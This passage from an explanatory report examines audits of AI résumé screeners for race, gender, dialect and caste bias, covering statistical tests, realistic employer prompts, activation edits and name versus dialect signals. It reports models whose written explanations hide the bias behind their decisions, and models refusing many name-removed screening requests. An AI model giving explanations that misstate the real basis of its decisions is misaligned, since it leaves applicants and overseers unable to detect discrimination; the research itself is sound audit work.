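A test of a single position can miss a large disparity when few people apply. Suppose 15 Black and 15 White people apply for a job, just enough to meet the researchers' minimum of 30, and the tool recommends nine of the White applicants. The gap is statistically significant only if the tool recommends three or fewer of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.33 or less, so a ratio of 0.5 would count as a pass.

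Without a significance test, an audit can instead make a fair tool look biased. If a fair tool recommended 60% of all such applicants on average, chance alone would put the Black–White ratio below 0.8 about one time in five. An employer with 50 small vacancies could expect about ten ratios below 0.8 from a tool with no bias.

The number of applicants an auditor needs also depends on how selective the employer is. The table shows the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.75 in a single test.

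| White selection rate | Black selection rate | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | about 170 |
| 30% | 22.5% | about 540 |
| 10% | 7.5% | about 2,000 |

Correcting for multiple tests raises these numbers further. The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received an average of about 490 applications each from Black people, partly because gaps are easier to detect in positions with many applicants. Equally serious gaps in positions with fewer applicants could have gone unnoticed.

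An auditor could get larger samples by combining positions that share a model. At pymetrics, 555 models served the 1,746 positions, so this would roughly triple the average number of applicants per comparison without mixing results from different models. Combining positions could still hide a gap at one employer whose applicants differed from the others', and it would not help with a model built for a single job that few people applied for.

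## Do models that pass simple tests discriminate in realistic hiring settings?

Unlike the pymetrics games, a résumé screener built on a language model lets each employer write its own prompt. A vendor might test the screener with a short, plain prompt and then sell it to employers whose prompts are long and specific.

### Short scenarios

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 2.0 a simple test that several later studies have reused. They used a language model to write 70 short yes-or-no decisions, from issuing a visa to making a job offer, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. In one, a firm must decide whether to hire a junior accountant with a strong degree and little experience. Filling the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and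 five racial groups produced 9,450 versions.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* compared each group's chance of getting a yes from Claude 2.0 with that of a 60-year-old white man. The model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial effect was smaller when names alone signalled race, and for Black names it was not significant. Most of the differences disappeared when the prompt either told the model that discrimination is illegal or asked it to think about how to avoid discrimination before deciding.

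The scenarios contained no real résumés or employers. A vendor could add a sentence to the prompt, rerun the test and report almost no bias, even if the model would still discriminate in realistic hiring settings.

### Adding an employer to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks kept the anti-bias instructions and made the rest of the prompt more realistic. They took more than 110 real résumés from information technology workers and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They then asked each model, one candidate at a time, whether to offer an interview.

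Every prompt contained one of four instructions. The first was a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second was Tamkin and colleagues' longer warning not to penalise or favour disadvantaged groups. The third was an instruction for the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement on equal opportunity.

The simple prompt contained little else. The realistic prompt named a company and quoted its careers page, and sometimes added the job's location or the top-10% rule.

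The table compares the simple version with one that used details from Meta. The models answered only yes or no. Each figure is an average across the four instructions, and a positive gap means the model accepted more Black candidates than White ones.

| Model | Gap, simple prompt (points) | Gap, Meta details (points) | Impact ratio for White candidates, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 0.75 |
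| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.97 |

The bias favoured Black candidates over White ones and, usually by less, women over men. With Meta's details, the average gender gap ranged from almost nothing in Gemma-2 27B to 6.8 points in Mistral. The cause of the bias is unknown. Meta's careers page praises diversity, but the gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted every such phrase. They also found bias in the same direction with text from General Motors and the software company Palantir.

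The gap depended on the combination of model and setting. With General Motors' details and the top-10% rule, Mistral's racial gap was 5.7 points, half as large as with Meta's details, while Gemma-2's was 5.3 points, up from 2.1 with Meta's. A test that used only the Meta prompt would have made Gemma-2 look nearly fair.

These prompts still leave out a detailed job description, which almost every employer would include. The résumés also came from one field. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that some models favoured Black and female candidates in certain occupations, including software engineering, so the gaps may not carry over to nursing or warehouse work.

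### Telling the model not to discriminate

The averages don't show the differences among the four instructions, and the most effective one varied by model. Tamkin and colleagues' warning held Mistral's racial gap to 4.1 points under Meta's details, while the other three instructions left it between 13 and 15. But with the same warning, Gemini's gap was 10.8 points, one of its two largest. The brief legal reminder worked best for GPT-4o, leaving a gap of 1.3 points, and the request to check for hidden assumptions worked worst, leaving 9.6. A vendor that switched models would therefore have to test the instructions again.

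Later work also gives reason to doubt that instructions prevent bias. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score them under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the name and gender made little difference, whereas removing the name nearly closed the gap. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests when the name was removed.

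*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instructions to ignore race or gender only partly reduced race and gender bias. The instructions also moved the models' answers further from those they gave when they had no information about race or gender, so telling a model to ignore race is not equivalent to hiding it.

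Hiding a candidate's race from a model is difficult because details other than names can reveal it. In one test, Karvonen and Marks signalled race through college alumni networks instead of names. They paired Howard with Georgetown, both in Washington, DC, and Morehouse with Emory, both in Atlanta, to keep location and academic standing similar. When the prompt included details about Meta, all four models they tested favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, the historically Black colleges, by 2.3 to 7.6 points.

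### Written reasoning

Karvonen and Marks tested whether models decide more fairly when asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. They report that this removed the racial bias in the Meta setting. In their raw figures, Gemini's gap disappeared, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate was still 3.8 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for White candidates.

Asking for reasoning also changed how strict the models were. Gemini accepted 49% of candidates when it answered only yes or no, and 87% when it reasoned first. A name can change the decision only for borderline candidates, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has few of them. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), asking for reasoning instead made models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate.

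Strictness may also explain part of the main result. A test that almost every applicant passes is poor at detecting bias, and Gemma-2 accepted 95% of candidates under the simple prompt. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% under the simple prompt to 40% with Meta's details. But strictness cannot easily explain everything. GPT-4o accepted slightly more candidates with Meta's details and reasoning (about 80%) than under the simple prompt (about 75%), yet its gap was more than three times as large.

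When Karvonen and Marks combined reasoning with the top-10% rule, the racial gaps returned, at 7.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.2 for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o. They used the older Claude because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under the rule. All three models accepted far more than 10% of candidates, with GPT-4o accepting about 20% and Claude 62%, perhaps because each model saw one candidate at a time and could not compare candidates.

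The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender as a factor. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed. One belonged to a military IT specialist with about 20 years' experience. The model chose to interview the candidate under the name Tamika Williams, citing transferable skills, but rejected the same candidate under the name Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience at a modern technology company. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to object to it.

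In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same résumés, and all seven wrote out their reasoning. Five favoured women and five favoured Black candidates, in most cases by 3 to 5 points. The researchers counted only biases that the models cited in fewer than 30% of the decisions that changed. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor unusually often, in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, against 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Reading explanations might therefore help with some models but not others.

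### The wording of the job advertisement

Employers also change a model's input whenever they write a new advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* tested the effect of this with 20 pairs of advertisements with the same job title but different descriptions. One version stressed equal opportunity and welcomed under-represented candidates. The other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. Six models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate.

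| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Cultural-fit wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |

White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings. The cultural-fit wording lowered non-White candidates' scores by more than White candidates', but on average this only nearly erased the non-White candidates' advantage. Only Mistral's gap reversed, with non-White candidates scoring 1.27 points below White ones. The study nevertheless presents the results as two opposite failures, with inclusive wording favouring non-White candidates and cultural-fit wording penalising them.

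The average gender gap did change direction with the type of advertisement. Men scored slightly higher than women, 6.85 to 6.72, for advertisements that called for competitive, decisive people. Women scored higher by a larger margin, 7.53 to 7.11, for those that stressed support and collaboration. Pooling the two types leaves women only about 0.14 points ahead. The job titles also differed between the types, but a follow-up test showed that most of the effect on women's scores came from the descriptions.

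This is weaker evidence about screening than Karvonen and Marks provide. The six models were small, the prompt stated each candidate's race or gender, and the profile omitted skills and experience. The models were also recommending jobs to people rather than screening applicants. With so little information, a model might reasonably infer that a candidate from an under-represented group would like an employer that welcomes such candidates.

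### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. They ran Tamkin and colleagues' short scenarios through a model, averaged the activations for White and for Black people, and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, the result is a direction, $u$, along which the model's activations differ by race. They found a direction for gender in the same way, and then changed the activations, $v$, while the model was screening résumés:

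$$v' = v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

Here $v\cdot u$ measures how far the activations lie along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The edit moves every candidate to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. If the groups averaged 3 and 7, candidates at 6.4 and 3.2 would both move to 5. The edit applies to both race and gender, at every layer and every piece of text.

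The edit requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on the two Gemma-3 models, Gemma-2 and Mistral. With Meta's details in the prompt, it changed Mistral's racial gap from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 in favour of White candidates, and reduced Gemma-3 12B's from 10.3 to 0.2. The edit also worked in the college test, although its directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This is the best evidence that the models were responding to race in that test rather than to a college's prestige. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit overcorrected, turning a 7.6-point gap in favour of the historically Black colleges into a 2.1-point gap in favour of the others.

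Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5 points, but those figures are averages over the four instructions. With the edit in place, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another, though its average over all four was less than 1. The edit also lowered that model's score on a general knowledge exam by 3.7 points, while the others lost about 1 or less. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B accepted 67% of all candidates after the edit, up from 54%, so an employer that used the edit to reduce bias might also lower its hiring standards unintentionally.

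An employer that rents GPT-4o over the internet cannot make this edit, although the model's developer could. Developers might also look inside a model for warning signs. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found internal signals that influenced hiring decisions and differed by race and gender, even when the decisions themselves did not clearly differ. Karvonen and Marks tried to use such signals to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings. They saw a suggestive pattern but had too few models to confirm it.

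### Newer models

Companies have since replaced most of these models. The closest test of recent ones is *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), which gave 572 CVs from 11 occupations, with job descriptions, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. It varied gender, ethnicity and region of origin, either by stating them or through names, and found no significant effect on the models' scores or rankings.

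The models were also inconsistent, which makes a small bias hard to detect. Across reruns with identical CVs, about 30% of Luna's top-five places and 18% of Sol's went to different candidates. Changing a candidate's demographic details altered the shortlists about as much as a rerun did, or less.

Gao and colleagues also found no significant racial gap in OpenAI's 2026 model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran that found no significant racial gap in 36 planned comparisons. These results are encouraging, but Karvonen and Marks's models also did well until the prompt named an employer. Ul Haq and colleagues did not add culture text or a strict quota, and they had their models score each CV against seven fixed criteria, which may itself limit bias. Nobody appears to have rerun the company prompts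 on models from late 2026.

### What an audit would see

Even if an auditor used a realistic prompt, the verdict would still depend on whether the auditor expressed the gap in selection rates as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, so it falls below four-fifths only when the gap exceeds a fifth of the higher rate. Rates of 50% and 61% differ by 11 points but pass with a ratio of 0.82, while rates of 5% and 10% differ by only 5 points but fail with a ratio of 0.50.

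Karvonen and Marks's data contain both situations:

| Model and setting | White candidates accepted | Black candidates accepted | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Meta details, legal reminder | 52.9% | 64.2% | 11.3 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, Meta details, average of four instructions | 56.1% | 62.7% | 6.6 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, Meta details, reasoning, top-10% rule, hidden-assumptions check | 6.3% | 12.6% | 6.3 | 0.50 |

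GPT-4o's two gaps are nearly the same size, yet one comfortably passes the four-fifths rule and the other fails badly. The failing ratio of 0.50 comes from just 14 acceptances of White candidates and 28 of Black candidates, so the true ratio could be much closer to 1. Claude passes even though its gap was the largest, with White candidates getting about 113 fewer interviews per 1,000 applications. Of the seven models in the earlier table, only Mistral falls below four-fifths with Meta's details. An auditor who applied the rule to the averages would pass the other six, including one with a gap of more than 10 points.

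An outcome audit of real use would at least cover the prompts that employers wrote. If an employer used Mistral with a prompt like the Meta one, and its Black and White applicants were equally qualified, the ratio of 0.75 would appear in its records. New York's formula would detect the disparity even though White applicants are the disadvantaged group.

Real applicants, however, do not come in matched pairs. Suppose a screener without racial bias would accept 60% of an employer's White applicants and 51% of its Black applicants, because the two groups differ in experience. Its impact ratio would be 0.85. A screener that also favoured Black names by 9 points would accept 60% of each group, for a ratio of 1.00. The audit would therefore give the biased screener the better score. A paired test would distinguish the two screeners, provided it used the employer's own prompt.

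Pooling records from several employers weakens the outcome audit further, because it can hide discrimination at one of them. Suppose a vendor combines records from ten employers of equal size, each with as many Black applicants as White ones. Nine use a plain prompt and get Mistral's results from the simple test, while the tenth gets Mistral's results with Meta's details. The pooled ratio is 0.97, even though the tenth employer's is 0.75.

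An outcome audit can find a gap only after the tool has screened real people. A New York employer that hasn't used a tool before can rely on other employers' records, but those records reflect the prompts those employers wrote.

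## Do tests that change only the name miss other signals of identity?

Most of the paired tests described so far signal race or gender with a name. Nearly every application has one, and a tester can change it without changing the applicant's qualifications. But a tool that treats two names alike may still respond to an applicant's dialect, college or hobbies.

### What names convey

Names carry information about more than race. An American employer may assume that Lakisha comes from a poorer family than Emily, and that Mildred is older than Madison. An unfamiliar surname may suggest that the applicant was born abroad. A gap in results between two names does not show which of these associations caused it.

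An unfamiliar name may also affect a model's response, regardless of the group it suggests. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models with Chilean surnames, which often indicate social class. Ten surnames suggested the elite, ten were common, and ten were rare but had no particular status. If a model treats elite surnames differently from common ones but the same as rare ones with no particular status, it is probably reacting to rarity rather than class.

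One of the models, Qwen 3.7 Max, scored the same profile about 3 points lower with an elite or common surname than with no name, and about 6 points lower with a rare surname. A paired test comparing only elite and common surnames would have shown almost no difference.

Deleting names does not solve the problem, as the earlier test with historically Black colleges showed. Hobbies can also indicate class. In simulated hiring decisions analysed in *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), AI agents treated polo or sailing as a sign of discipline. This favouritism disadvantages applicants without such hobbies, even when the agents write nothing negative about them. The paper's automatic measure of bias searched for unfavourable remarks, so it often missed this favouritism.

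### How researchers found dialect bias

The best evidence on signals other than names concerns African American English. In the 1960s, linguists began playing listeners recordings in two languages or dialects and asking them to judge the speakers' characters. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this method to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

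The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. In one pair, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They put both versions of each tweet into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race and the two versions had the same meaning, so any consistent difference came from the dialect. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

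When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with being passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. For people who wrote in the dialect, its top five adjectives were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant.

The models' decisions followed the second pattern. Across the models tested, the jobs most strongly linked to the dialect included cook, soldier and guard, and the least linked included psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English.

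Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using people's ratings of its answers. GPT-3.5 described African Americans more favourably, but its associations with the dialect had not significantly improved. Training that helps a model pass a test of its stated views may therefore leave its response to dialect unchanged. The experiment shows that the prejudice exists, but because the models had only a tweet to judge each person by, it does not show that the prejudice would outweigh the information in a résumé.

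### Names and dialect compared

In early 2026, Petter Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tested the same 19 models on both names and dialect. In the name test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about the people in 211 short biographies in which only the name changed. In the dialect test, they read 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each in both African American and standard English.

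Names and dialect had opposite effects on whether the models considered someone hireable. On average, a Black name raised the share of yes answers by 3.1 percentage points compared with a White name, and an Arab name raised it by 7.6 points. Writing in African American English lowered it by 30.5 points. Both signals lowered ratings of self-discipline, Black names by 6.0 points and the dialect by 14.8. With the dialect, the share of texts that the models considered professional in tone also fell by 77.4 points, and the share of writers they considered educated fell by 68.8.

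Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected, and even overcorrected, the bias people test for most often. An auditor who changed only names and asked only about hireability would report a small advantage for Black applicants.

The size of the dialect effect is less certain than its direction. Törnberg constructed the texts by systematically adding dialect features, and only the 15 introductions tested hireability. Many people who speak African American English switch to standard English when they apply for a job, and a résumé of job titles and dates may contain no dialect. A chat with a recruiting bot or a transcript of a recorded interview is more likely to contain it.

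### Is it race or formality?

A model that gives lower ratings to African American English may be responding to race or to register, meaning how formal the writing is. Törnberg argues that the dialect has consistent rules, so nothing about the language justifies a lower rating. But judgments of professional tone depend partly on convention, and most employers expect standard English. The 77-point gap is therefore weak evidence of racial prejudice. The 17.9-point gap in perceived intelligence is better evidence, because informal writing is a poor indicator of intelligence.

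Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects or errors could explain the effect in three older families of models. They measured how strongly a text evoked old stereotypes of African Americans, such as laziness. African American English scored 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015, and Indian English 0.006, which was not distinguishable from zero. They also introduced random errors into standard English. This text was much harder for the models to process than African American English, yet it evoked the stereotypes less strongly. A general bias against dialects or errors therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

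Formality could still explain part of the effect. "Ain't" and spellings such as "chattin", which appear in many people's casual writing, also evoked the stereotypes. They did so about half as strongly as the habitual "be" in "she be drinking", which is more distinctive of African American English.

To test whether a tool penalizes African American English itself or only informality, an auditor could write the same application in formal standard English, informal standard English and African American English. The auditor would first check that readers found the last two equally informal. Suppose the tool accepted 60%, 50% and 35% of these versions, respectively. Informality would account for 10 points of the 25-point gap, but not the other 15. An Appalachian English version would help show whether the remaining penalty was specific to a dialect associated with Black Americans. The auditor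 should also vary the job, since formal writing matters more for a press officer than for a warehouse worker. Even a penalty for informality alone could raise a question of disparate impact if it disproportionately excluded Black applicants.

### What association tests predict

Researchers can also look for hidden bias by testing which ideas a model connects, without asking for its opinion of a group. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with other concepts.

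GPT-4 did well on existing tests. It gave the correct "not enough info" answer to 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions and showed little bias in 70 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers then gave it a list of words and asked it to write "white" or "black" after each. In one response, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and random pairing would average zero. In a gender version, the tester adds the share of career words paired with a man's name to the share of family words paired with a woman's name, then subtracts 1. If a model paired six of seven career words with Ben and five of seven family words with Julia, it would score 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57.

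Bai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the White candidate as the executive. The researchers found less bias when they described one person at a time and asked for a yes-or-no answer. This matters for audits because many employers use tools to rank applicants, while many paired tests assess each application separately.

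The association score partly predicted GPT-4's choices. An increase of one point, from no bias to the maximum, multiplied the odds of a stereotyped choice by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made such choices half the time, one with a score of 1 would make them about 73% of the time. But the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, so the first answer may have influenced the second. They also designed the decisions to mirror the word lists, and acknowledge that this makes the test less realistic.

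Abdullah X separated the two tasks and gave the models real evidence of merit. When Gemini 3.6 Flash guessed a person's schooling from a surname alone, it rated elite surnames 62 points higher for status than common ones on a 100-point scale. But the surname made almost no difference when the model assessed otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Across the eight models, the correlation between bias in associations and bias in decisions was 0.20 and not statistically significant. Eight models are too few to rule out a stronger relationship, but the correlation across 80 combinations of model and surname pair was even weaker, at 0.07.

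Earlier research was also mixed, according to a review in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025). Scores also depend on a model's settings. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes. Letting Claude Opus 4.1 reason before answering cut its average score from 0.59 to 0.18, but the same change barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. An association test can help an auditor choose which jobs or groups to examine, but it cannot replace a test of decisions.

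### Caste and region in India

Fixed demographic categories can hide discrimination no matter how the auditor signals identity. Caste, a hereditary social rank, still affects who gets which jobs in India, and surnames often reveal it. *DECASTE* (2025) examines language models' stereotypes about marginalised castes. But New York's categories would count people from every caste as Asian.

Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose three of 12 engineering candidates. Four had surnames from the Scheduled Castes (which include the groups once called untouchables), four from the Scheduled Tribes (India's indigenous peoples), and four from other groups. Over 1,000 rounds with randomly assigned names, the models shortlisted people from the two marginalised groups "only 16% of the time". Equal treatment would have given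 each candidate a 25% chance and the marginalised groups two-thirds of the places, so 16% is a large shortfall whether it refers to each candidate's chance or the groups' share of places.

However, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) later tested four newer models on résumés for 14 jobs and found no significant average effect of caste surnames. Individual scores sometimes differed sharply. One model gave the same weakened IT résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar (Nadar is a marginalised-caste surname in the study) and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other examples favoured the marginalised group, so the differences may come from particular names rather than caste bias. The results may differ from Zaveri and Shah's because the models were newer or because the task was different. Zaveri and Shah made the models choose between candidates, while Roy and colleagues had them score one résumé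 at a time.

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) tested how names and ways of speaking affect AI hiring scores. The researchers removed names and places from interview transcripts of job seekers in India and the UK, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score them. The Indian transcripts scored lower on hireability, and a gap of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale remained after the researchers controlled for features such as sentence length and vocabulary. When they added names suggesting different castes, regions and genders to 50 Indian transcripts, GPT-4o's scores showed no robust difference.

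A name test alone would have missed the gap between the countries, but that gap may not be due to bias. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more experience to describe.

Adding more categories would help, but choosing them is difficult. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fairness benchmark for India that covers 85 castes, religions, regions and tribes. Few employers have enough applicants to compare that many groups. An auditor who asks a language model to invent test applicants may also leave some groups out. When Zaveri and Shah asked for typical Indian workers' names, at most 4% of the surnames in any broad category of occupations were Scheduled Caste and at most 1% were Scheduled Tribe, although these groups make up about 18% and 16% of the workforce. Asking for names from each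 district raised the shares but did not reproduce the real differences between districts.

### What an outcome audit would catch

An outcome audit that uses applicants' self-reported race can pick up a penalty for dialect or college that nobody thought to test for, but the effect may be too diluted for the tool to fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool accepts 50% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants who write in standard English, but only 20% of those who write in African American English. If a fifth of Black applicants use the dialect, the overall Black rate is 44% and the impact ratio is 0.88. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if more than a third of Black applicants used the dialect. If the tool also favoured Black names by 3 percentage points, as Törnberg's models did on average, the ratio would rise to 0.94.

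An audit that uses self-reported race detects class or age bias only if the affected people are concentrated in particular racial groups. It can miss caste bias completely. For example, a tool might accept 60% of Asian applicants from dominant castes, 40% of those from marginalised castes and 50% of White applicants. If the two caste groups are the same size, the audit will report an impact ratio of 1.00 between Asian and White applicants.

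## When can a paired test's verdict be trusted?

Paired tests of language models have found bias in favour of minority applicants, bias against them and no bias at all, sometimes in the same model. Some of these conflicting results reflect real differences between models or conditions of use. Others come from how researchers built the tests. An auditor who confuses the two may fail a fair tool or pass a biased one.

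### Old models and new ones

Lukk compares eight earlier audits of language models. Two found bias in favour of women or minorities, four found bias against them, and two found some of each. Huy Nghiem and colleagues' 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B found the sharpest contradiction. The models preferred women when picking from a set of job candidates, but offered equally qualified women less than men when proposing a salary for one candidate at a time.

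The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues gave the same pairs of profiles and the same prompt to 14 models, so differences in the results must come from the models. The table shows seven of the models. Positive gaps favour White or male names, negative gaps favour Black or female names, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Model | Released | Profiles accepted | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
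|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

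The researchers suggest that developers' training first pushed models past neutrality into favouring minority names, and has since moved them back towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that account. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the panel, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, and only one of the 14 models dates from 2023.

Two of the four audits in Lukk's comparison that found bias against women or minorities tested only GPT-3.5, so they agree with the result for that model here. Model age cannot explain Nghiem and colleagues' findings, because the same two models produced both results. Recent models also differ from one another. Ul Haq and colleagues found no significant bias in two GPT-6 models, but they found small biases, mainly through names, in JEV, a model built to make decisions rather than write text.

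An average gap also doesn't show how often the decision differs between the two names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two profiles different answers in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs, or 7.4%. Of those, 904 favoured the Black name and 871 the White one, so they nearly cancelled out in the average. The names may not have caused these differences, because a model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a test of six models in which 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated prompts led to a different action, depending on the model. Until an auditor has measured how often this happens, a changed decision in a single pair is not evidence of bias.

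### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk argues that the form of the question also matters. FairFund-Bench gave 14 models requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

On average, the models rated Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants averaged 0.067 places below White ones. Hispanic claimants averaged 0.044 places below, a gap that chance could explain, and Black claimants did about as well as White ones. The reversal is therefore clear only for Asian claimants, and it is small, equivalent to losing one place in one ranking out of 15.

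The ranking instructions did not provide for ties, so a model that followed them had to put identical requests in some order. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested the effect of forced choice using résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney. They varied a section on activities and interests to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When nine models had to choose one résumé from each pair, the comparison with Anglo candidates produced an impact ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94% of pairs, and the gap disappeared. Under forced choice, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first.

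Chen and Xiao call the ratio of 0.39 spurious, which is fair for a tool that can return equal scores. But an employer with one interview slot may want a tool that always picks someone, and its applicants would face the forced-choice version.

The money task produced the largest contrast. The average racial gap across models was $36 when requests differed only in names and $121 in disguised tests. An equal share among four claimants is $2,500, so even the larger gap is about 5% of a share.

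Some of the increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap without regard to its direction, so chance gaps could not cancel out. Chance variation is large when a model weighs different stories against each other and zero when it always splits the money equally. If an unbiased model's racial gap varied by chance with a standard deviation of $100, its average size would be about $80. Comparing arbitrary groups of claimants of the same race would have shown how much of the $121 was chance, but FairFund-Bench does not include that comparison.

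### A stricter test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. For each field they took 12 fictitious applications from AgentFairBench, a public benchmark, and combined them with the 40 names from FairFund-Bench. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four with ties allowed.

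Most of the evidence on ranking comes from disguised tests. The table shows how such a test can hide the comparison between races while keeping it fair.

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, strong | Black, good | Hispanic, fair | Asian, weak |
| 2 | Black, fair | White, weak | Asian, strong | Hispanic, good |
| 3 | Hispanic, weak | Asian, fair | White, good | Black, strong |
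| 4 | Asian, good | Hispanic, strong | Black, weak | White, fair |

No single prompt looks like a bias test, because the four applicants differ in obvious ways. But across the four prompts, each race is paired once with each level of application quality and once with each position in the list. If White applicants do better on average over many such sets, better applications or list positions can't be the reason.

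Vohra and Ravikiran also ran a placebo version, in which they took all four names from the same race and sex and split them into arbitrary groups. Any gap between those groups is a measure of what the design produces by chance. FairFund-Bench lacked this comparison.

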